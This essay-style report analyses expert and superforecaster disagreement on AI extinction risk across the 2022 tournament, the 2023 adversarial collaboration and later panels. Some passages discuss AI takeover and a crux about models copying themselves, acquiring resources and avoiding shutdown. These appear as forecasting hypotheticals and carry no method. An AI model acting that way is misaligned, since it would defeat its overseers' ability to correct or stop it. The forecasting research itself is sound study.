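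Months of discussion may have been unable to resolve this kind of disagreement. Both sides expected AI to become very capable. The median expert forecast an advanced AI system, under a long technical definition, for 2046 and the median superforecaster for 2060. The two groups differed much more on its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

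A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in the tournament, and the AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Assuming the arrival of such AI narrowed the gap between the two groups by only about a sixth in log-odds. The comparison is rough because the survey question covered extinction from any cause.

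Most of the dispute was about whether very capable AI would kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One pointed out that getting below 5,000 survivors would mean reaching uncontacted tribes and billionaires in bunkers. The other side replied that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. No event in the next few years would clearly show which argument is better.

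Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had warned that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims. In their 2025 paper on the results, they add a psychological explanation. People who expect to be scored soon have a reason to look for evidence that they are wrong, but they turn to confirming their views as the chance of an embarrassing result recedes. Karger and colleagues support this with two findings about the strongest proponents of AI risk. Their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme while their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

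The second finding is more telling, because people who had listened carefully to the other side should have known roughly what it thought. The first finding has an innocent explanation, which Karger gives in the interview. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially and someone who expects it to level off may agree about the next two years and disagree completely about 2100, without either avoiding evidence.

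Confirmation-seeking also poorly explains which side moved. If it were strongest among the people most worried about AI, the AI experts should have changed their forecasts least, but they were the side that moved. Their median could still have fallen if moderate experts lowered their forecasts while the most worried kept theirs. Testing that would require each expert's first and last forecasts, sorted by how worried the expert was at the start.

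## The same tournament scored in 2025: whether the movement was toward the truth

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Nobody can yet score the forecasts about extinction, including the AI experts' halved estimate. But the same teams also made forecasts on the resolved questions, and their accuracy there gives some idea of which side had more to learn from the other.

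### Overall accuracy

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median does better than 57% of participants. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

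The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile. That advantage was more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups, so an organiser with access to these people in 2022 would have gained far more by taking their median than by working out which group to trust. Taking a median requires no persuasion, and persuasion can even weaken the benefit of combining forecasts by giving teammates the same errors, as happened in the language-model panels whose members all read the same documents.

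The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly.

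Questions like these can also make two groups look more alike than they are. If one group gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. A difference in skill on the few contested questions can be hard to detect among many such near-ties. The overall result is good evidence that neither group was generally better, but it is weak evidence about any particular subject.

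### AI progress and climate technology

The table gives the forecasts for six of the resolved questions. For the first four, each figure is the probability a group assigned to the result that occurred.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition-style maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | Occurred |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | Occurred |
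| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | Occurred |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, experts gave the four AI results a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. These forecasts would have had average Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

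The experts' lead on AI is hard to dismiss as luck, though the four results are weaker evidence than they seem. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the right figure is well below 65.

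The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen to cost less than half of what it did, and they overestimated direct air capture by a factor of 60. The superforecasters were also far too optimistic, overestimating air capture by a factor of 32. The tournament recruited only nine climate specialists, so the experts' medians on these two questions probably rest on very few people.

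In all six rows, the specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. Progress in AI was faster than even the specialists expected, while progress in climate technology was slower than even the superforecasters expected. This looks more like a consistent difference in optimism than a difference in skill between subjects. Cancer researchers, who were more confident about replications in their own area, may have been similarly optimistic. A rule that experts should always yield would have improved the forecasts on hydrogen and air capture but worsened them on the four AI results, and a rule that superforecasters should always yield would have had the opposite effect.

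Neither group could have forecast the climate questions accurately by adopting the other's figures. An expert who fully adopted the superforecasters' figure for hydrogen would have cut their error only from $4.00 to $3.00 per kilogram. To reach the true price, the experts would have had to move four times as far, a yield of 4. British laypeople forecasting COVID-19 deaths had the same problem.

### What the largest AI training run would cost

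The clearest case of experts yielding on a question with a checkable answer was the cost of computing power for the largest AI experiment, which the tournament asked participants to forecast for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. One superforecaster who took part wrote that the AI experts' median fell from $10 billion to $180 million after the persuasion stages, and that forecasts converged more here than on most other AI questions. He didn't give a year for these figures, but of the three, only 2030 fits the other forecasts. The tournament report's chart also shows that experts started far above the superforecasters and came down sharply, while the superforecasters rose a little.

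Calculating an exact yield would require the superforecasters' starting figure for 2030. The final medians for that year were $100 million among participants sceptical about AI risk and $156 million among those concerned about it. If the superforecasters began near $100 million, the experts crossed 99% of the gap in dollars, or 87% on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that could be in the millions or the billions. The experts' yield on AI-caused extinction, measured in log-odds, was 0.29.

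Very few people produced this collapse. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered this question and each of two related ones, along with 14 to 21 experts from all fields, 5 or 6 of whom specialised in AI. With so few people, one change of mind could have moved the median by billions, so we can't tell from the figures whether the experts lowered their forecasts as a group.

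Another question suggests how much such a small group's forecasts can differ from those of its colleagues. The AI experts' 25% chance of world economic growth above 15% in a single year was the median of five people. Hadshar reports that 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey after the tournament, and their median was 5%. Some may have changed their minds in between, and the survey did not pay for good answers. But many of the five's colleagues had skipped the question in the tournament, and people with strong views on a subject are more likely to answer an optional question about it.

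#### Comparing the forecasts with what training runs cost

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives final medians for 2024 of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for all the experts. The superforecasters' median 5th percentile was $10 million and their median 95th percentile was $70 million.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2023 that OpenAI had spent about $43 million on computing power to train GPT-4 in 2022. Allowing for growth, it put the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million. These estimates are rough because OpenAI had not published the cost. The question asked about the most expensive experiment so far, a record that can only rise, so if Epoch was right, the superforecasters' $35 million forecast was already too low when they submitted it in October 2022.

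The experts' $60 million was closer, though it was almost certainly too low as well. Epoch expected spending on the largest runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year. Starting from $61 million in 2023, that gives $82 million to $117 million in 2024, above both medians and the top of the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters did not all agree, however. The one who described the experts' fall had forecast $300 million for 2024, and in mid-2023 he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a model Anthropic was planning.

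For 2030, the same growth rates give a range of about $470 million to $5.7 billion. The AI experts' first median, $10 billion, was 1.7 times the top of that range, and their final median, $180 million, was less than 40% of the bottom. On these figures, the experts were right to lower their forecast but lowered it too far. The superforecasters started at $100 million, so the experts would have ended inside the range with a yield of between 0.12 and 0.66 on the logarithmic scale, but their yield was 0.87.

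This calculation extends a 2023 trend by seven years, and spending growth could have sped up or slowed since. If it sped up, as the AI experts had originally expected, their concession was a larger mistake. One early reader of the tournament report thought that even their first forecasts were too low. If spending stalled, the final median would look better, but it implies that the record would only triple between 2023 and 2030.

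#### The arguments that brought the estimate down

Each team wrote a summary of its reasoning. In the summaries Hadshar quotes, the case for low spending rested heavily on recent history. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Another argued that if spending kept growing at its earlier rate, it would soon exceed the total budgets of the biggest companies. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size.

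One team made a more technical argument based on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had shown in 2022 that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team reasoned that, since text was running short, GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla and the next models would need less computing power.

Forecasters who expected high spending argued that rich companies were competing to build AI, that profitable AI would attract more investment, and that a government might fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Some followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, whose 2020 model of AI progress assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025. Cotra became less confident of that in 2022.

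The argument from stable costs was reasonable given the public evidence, but it was false. By Epoch's estimate, the cost had already risen to more than four times the supposed plateau before the tournament closed, but OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4 and outsiders didn't know the cost. An expert who suspected this from conversations in the field would have had no evidence to show a sceptical teammate. The superforecaster quoted above had the same difficulty with AI progress in general. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected the recent advances were hype, and that in 2022 he could put little evidence against this into words.

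Some teams also seem to have misread the question. They justified low forecasts partly by saying that the most expensive experiments might never become public. But the question counted unpublished experiments too, and a panel of experts was to settle the answer if no authoritative source existed. Cotra expected unreleased models to cost between two and eight times as much as published ones, so counting them should have pushed forecasts up.

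A generalist with a clear historical trend can argue more easily in writing than an expert whose information is hard to share. That can be an advantage when the trend holds. Here it probably helped persuade a few specialists to give up most of a forecast that had been too high but had the direction right.

The consequences go beyond one question, because analysts use such forecasts as inputs. Epoch's model uses growth in spending, better algorithms and other factors to estimate when AI will transform the economy. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts for spending and algorithms, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. Hadshar stresses that most participants would probably have rejected the model's assumptions, so these dates are not the participants' own.

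### First forecasts against final ones

The training-cost question is a single case with an unusually large movement, so it can't represent the other 37 or so. The natural test would be to score each participant's private first forecast and final forecast on the resolved questions and see which was closer to the outcome. The institute's summary of its 2025 results compares groups of participants, but does not compare their first forecasts with their last. Even that comparison might be unreliable, because few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the short-run questions.

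The final scores don't show whether the tournament's months of argument made its forecasts more accurate, because the two groups could have reached equal accuracy in different ways. The experts might have started out worse and caught up by listening to the superforecasters. They might also have started out better and given up their lead, as seems to have happened on training costs. Or the discussion might have changed little on most questions, which fits the small movements on the other long-run risks.

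The final scores show which side would have gained by yielding more. On the four AI results, a superforecaster who moved a little further toward the experts would have become more accurate, and an expert who moved further toward the superforecasters would have become less accurate. On hydrogen and air capture, the experts would have gained by moving further toward the superforecasters. The experts' median on AI-caused extinction also moved toward the superforecasters, but the scores on the other AI questions don't establish that this move was in the wrong direction.

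The benchmarks measured how quickly AI systems would improve, and the superforecasters were clearly too sceptical about that. But most of the dispute over extinction was about what very capable AI would do. A superforecaster could accept the benchmark results, expect advanced AI sooner, and still think it very unlikely that AI would kill nearly everyone. The results are a reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates of extinction risk somewhat, but they don't show that the experts' original 6% or final 3% was right.

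### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

If people who forecast the next three years well also agreed about the next eighty, their long-range views would deserve extra weight. To check, the institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

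The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of extinction risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics. But accuracy in predicting actual events was not linked to lower estimates, which removes one argument that the experts should yield.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because noise in either measure pulls the correlation toward zero. Each participant answered only some of the 38 questions, so luck affected their accuracy score. The long-run answers were noisy too. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, but in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 and only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%.

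If half of the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest value that would be statistically significant among 169 people. So the tournament could easily have missed a modest correlation, though probably not a strong one.

The scores also combine subjects, so someone who foresaw the AI results but overestimated climate technology and someone who did the opposite could both end up with average scores. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be related to views on AI risk even if general accuracy isn't, but that would be hard to detect with only a few AI questions resolved.

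More questions will resolve in 2030, including further ones on AI spending, hydrogen and air capture, and the share of electricity from sun and wind. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI experts at 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99% and the experts 91%, which would be only weak evidence in the superforecasters' favour.

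## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The tournament's two sides disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to humanity, which the questions that resolved by 2025 could not show. The Forecasting Research Institute had addressed this disagreement in the spring of 2023, when it asked 22 people to focus only on AI and work out together why they disagreed. In this format, called an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree in advance on evidence that would settle their dispute or at least show where it lies.

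The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design an experiment together, write down what each expects, and publish the result jointly, with a neutral arbiter to settle arguments. In the usual academic dispute, researchers instead publish a criticism and a reply, then go back to experiments that suit their own theories. Kahneman used the method in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig, who disputed his finding that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. In 1988, before the method had this name, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez jointly designed experiments to settle a dispute about goal-setting. More recently, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examined whether language models could help by organising the evidence and proposing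 experiments.

The 2023 project used only part of Kahneman's method because researchers cannot run experiments on human extinction. Participants wrote down which events before 2030 would change their minds, and must now wait to find out whether those events happen.

### Two camps of eleven

The organisers chose the sceptics from people who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned camp, the organisers sought people likely to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Rosenberg and colleagues class all eleven concerned participants as domain experts, though some were generalist researchers who knew AI well. The camps therefore divide people by opinion and only roughly by expertise.

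Over eight weeks, participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for events that would change either person's mind. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when forum exchanges became combative.

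The sceptics also read essays arguing that AI might transform this century, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned camp had no equivalent programme on the sceptics' case. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. If exposure to the other side's case were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have moved further.

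### The movement, and who caused it

| Median forecast | Before | After | Yield in points | Yield in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Whether one side seems to have given way depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned camp made almost all the concessions, and the gap between the camps closed by 20%. In log-odds, the gap closed by only 8%, as both camps barely moved and the concerned camp shifted only about one and a half times as far as the sceptics.

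The individual forecasts cast doubt even on the 0.20. The median of the concerned camp's eleven forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the same person held that position before and after. This participant went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected. If that person had stayed at 25%, the concerned median would not have moved, even though five others lowered their forecasts. The largest fall, from 60% to 30%, also came from someone who cited the shift in public attitudes.

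Only one of the six participants who lowered their forecasts explicitly credited the project's discussions. That participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control but some humans survive, which do not meet the definition of existential catastrophe. The change therefore hardly reflects agreement with people who doubt that AI will take control.

The sceptics cited other people more often when explaining their changes. One doubled a forecast because most participants were above it, citing the wisdom of crowds, much as a Delphi panellist might. Another raised a forecast after discussing the theory that AIs with very different goals would all seek power, and after learning that someone else's estimate was higher than expected, then lowered it again because they expected regulation to slow the technology. A third moved from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking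 about a dangerous period in which AI has growing control over humans but not complete superiority. The sceptics may have been the more persuadable camp, at least in small ways that don't show up in a median.

### Cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the dispute. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the best of them into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk from AI if it happened.

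One of the strongest cruxes was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic gave this conclusion a 1% chance. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

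A tenfold rise sounds like a large concession, but the sceptics thought they would almost certainly never have to make it. The law of total probability says that today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × r

Solving for r gives about 0.091%, the forecast if evaluators find nothing. The sceptic expects a 1% chance that the forecast will rise by 0.9 points and a 99% chance that it will fall by 0.009 points. The average size of the change, in either direction, is about 0.02 points. A person who thinks an outcome is very unlikely must also think that evidence is very unlikely to change their mind.

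During a call, one sceptic was asked, in effect, how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change their forecast. The sceptic said about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, and the sceptic raised theirs tenfold.

Rosenberg and colleagues rank cruxes by *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of the final outcome. If C is the crux and U is the existential catastrophe, then

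value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)). D is the average gain in logarithmic score from forecasting q instead of p when q is correct. For the sceptic in the example, the result is about 2% of the value of asking an oracle whether AI will cause the catastrophe. The example combines three separate medians, though, and the median of the sceptics' own values on this question was 0.9%.

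A crux has no value to a forecaster if its answer would not change their estimate of the risk. In the project's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3% and gave a 15% chance to a wave of serious cyberattacks that relied on AI, but would have kept the 3% estimate if the attacks happened. Six of the questions had no value to the median person in either camp, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

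#### When an answer would narrow the gap

The replication question was also the best at bringing the camps together, but the expected effect was small. The organisers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and the median pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if they did not, while Blake's would stay near 0.2% either way, so a positive finding would push the two further apart and a negative one would bring them closer. The organisers expected the answer to remove about 5% of their 22.7-point disagreement, or roughly one point.

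That one point comes entirely from Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the crux was. Blake gave it 15% and Yael 31.5%, and the organisers used 22%. Yael's forecast falls if nothing turns up, so using a probability lower than Yael's own reduces Yael's expected forecast. If the two had agreed on the probability, each would have expected their own forecast to stay the same on average, and the expected gap in points would not have changed. Convergent cruxes are best sought among near-term events to which the two sides give very different probabilities, and these are scarce when both sides expect similar things in the next few years.

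Some concerned participants would have been reassured if tests had caught dangerous abilities by 2030, because they would have taken it as a sign that testing worked. Others would have been more worried because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Since members of the same camp can interpret an event differently, identifying a crux may not be enough to predict which way the camp will move.

### Cruxes that have already been answered

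The replication question still appears to be open. Its standard is demanding because evaluators must find all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them.

At least one other crux has, in substance, been resolved. The question was whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, or one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, appeared in November 2026 and was made with AI. The project's rules leave the formal verdict to a panel, which has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces.

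The median sceptic had given such a proof a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics did better. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, but on this question, one of the hardest tests, they expected more progress than the concerned camp did. The result should hardly affect the dispute, because both camps had said in advance that such a proof would change their estimates of the risk from AI only a little. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% with a proof and 0.10% without one, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% with a proof and about 24% without one.

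Another crux, whether an AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030, is close to a yes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters. Parity falls short of the crux's standard, and Dominus disputes how much the scores behind the claim measure. The concerned camp put the chance of a yes at 33%, and the sceptics put it at 19%. A yes would have doubled the median sceptic's forecast, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

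### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible causes of the disagreement.

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that superforecasters never took in the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts never met a thoughtful sceptic. The 2023 project gave people far more time, and in a survey at the end each camp could summarise the other's main arguments. The sceptics knew that the concerned camp worried about how hard it is to give AI safe goals, and the concerned camp knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard. However, one reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Still, the median sceptic had put in 80 hours, so it is hard to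 blame the result on inattention.

If the camps disagreed mainly about the next few years, they should have agreed once they imagined a particular event happening, but they mostly didn't. For the median participant in each camp, even that person's own best crux had only 5% (concerned) or 10% (sceptics) of the value of an oracle.

These estimates are shaky. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, first allowing ten minutes for a forecast and then about an hour. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant would have raised their risk estimate to 37% if the disasters happened, but after an hour the median participant would have lowered it to 17%. Participants also struggled to predict their own changes of mind. The concerned camp often expected particular policies to have little effect, yet three of its members lowered their forecasts within weeks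 because politicians and the public were paying more attention. So the small value of the near-term cruxes may partly reflect how bad people are at guessing what will persuade them.

The two camps' long-run expectations were closer than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned camp saw an 88% chance. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, robots to lag behind software, and companies and governments to hold back some powerful systems.

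The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The two camps put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40% and 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as substantial evidence that the dispute is partly about timing. I would give it less weight, because a sceptic who gives 20% to the years after 2200 may be expressing ignorance about a very distant period more than worry about AI, and because the wider set of outcomes includes people using AI to oppress one another.

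The wording of the main question also matters. One commenter who worries about AI taking control thought the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected. But the two groups still disagreed when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That gap is wider in percentage points than the one between their final forecasts of existential catastrophe, but narrower in log-odds.

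The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually fail, while the concerned camp started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. A participant called Teshi said the two camps assumed different default outcomes. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, which gives a low risk, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a high one. Both calculations can be valid, and the estimate depends largely on which one a person starts with.

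The camps also trusted different people. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable one for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. That question had no value to the median sceptic, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their own estimates.

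If the people whose judgment someone trusts most all change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen some evidence. Following them before knowing what it was is reasonable and need not be tribal loyalty. But it limits what a mixed panel can achieve, because in an ordinary conversation between the two sides, each hears mainly from people whose change of mind it would discount.

Calling the difference a worldview may go too far, though. One commenter pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned camp trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on this one. Another suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to give a theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Neither possibility is hard to test. Researchers could have the same people debate another subject on which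 the generalists expect a break with the past.

### Whether the selection decided the result

The organisers chose participants for being either sceptical or concerned about AI risk, so a natural objection is that this predetermined the result. In the comments on the announcement, a participant in the 2022 tournament argued that the concerned camp's case must be weak if it could not persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Others replied that failing to persuade people chosen for disagreeing is very different from failing to persuade a random group of superforecasters.

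The objection is right about the size of the gap. The two groups were chosen to be far apart, so the 25-point gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts and generalists are in general. But nobody chose participants for refusing to change, so the objection doesn't apply to whether they changed their forecasts. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics made this point in the comments. The sceptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their low forecasts by a few points, but they didn't.

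The selection process probably favoured stubborn participants indirectly. The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had heard the case for AI risk for months and their estimates had stayed below 1%. The concerned participants were recommended for their ability to present their side clearly, and people who often argue a case in public have more to lose by abandoning it. A second group of superforecasters, with initial estimates between 1% and 5%, would have been a useful comparison because they had shown some willingness to take the risk seriously. The project's results are good evidence that long discussion does not move committed people much, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

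### Collaborations between scientists

Scientists who can test their disagreement by experiment don't often convert one another either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave complicated answers. No scholar thought the results had favoured the opponent more, and five complained that the opponent had not changed position enough. An arbiter of several projects said, "I don't think I have seen anybody entirely change their mind."

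The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because every respondent had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people remembered about their beliefs instead of measuring them before and after, as the AI project did. Those measurements are one of the AI project's advantages over most collaborations between scientists.

Kahneman's last well-known adversarial collaboration did produce concessions. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using reports of people's feelings he had collected through a smartphone app, found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the facilitator, and published the result as *Income and emotional well-being*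 (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

Kahneman and Killingsworth found the plateau only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample, whose unhappiness stopped easing at an income of about $100,000. For the rest, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman accepted that his questions with Deaton could not tell moderately happy people from very happy ones, so the study had measured unhappiness. Killingsworth accepted that his averages had hidden the plateau among the unhappy. Kahneman conceded more, since his original claim was about people in general and held only for a minority.

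The second comparison, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither ran the experiments, recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

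The researchers did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain and mostly did not find the second burst. Each theory also had some successes, and neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters can always blame a failed prediction on the instruments or on the assumptions that connect a theory to a particular experiment, and a theory's leading supporters know those assumptions better than anyone.

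The dispute over income and happiness was easier to settle because both sides were describing the same kind of data, and one careful reanalysis could show where each had gone wrong. The consciousness researchers disagreed about a deeper theory, and the AI forecasters disagreed about events that have not happened, so the camps in both disputes could keep their main beliefs whatever the early evidence showed.

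The clearest concession in the consciousness dispute came from a side bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who later became a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023 and paid with a case of wine. The AI project's participants have similarly recorded how future evidence would change their views. The median sceptic said they would move to 1% if evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, and the institute can later ask whether they did.

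## Panels that forecast side by side without debating, 2024–2026

Some panels put the same questions to experts and superforecasters without having them debate. If such a panel answers a question twice, any change must come mostly from events and the panelists' own thinking, so the panel works much like the control group that the 2022 tournament lacked. Most of these studies asked their questions only once, so they measure the gap between the groups but not whether either group's forecasts changed. One large panel on AI has now repeated a question.

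### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue them for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in IARPA's tournament.

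Not all LEAP panelists answer every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Many of LEAP's experts therefore know more about the effects of AI than about how it works. This seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the four groups.

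Panellists read a question with its definitions and any historical baseline. For most quantities they give a median forecast and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for experts.

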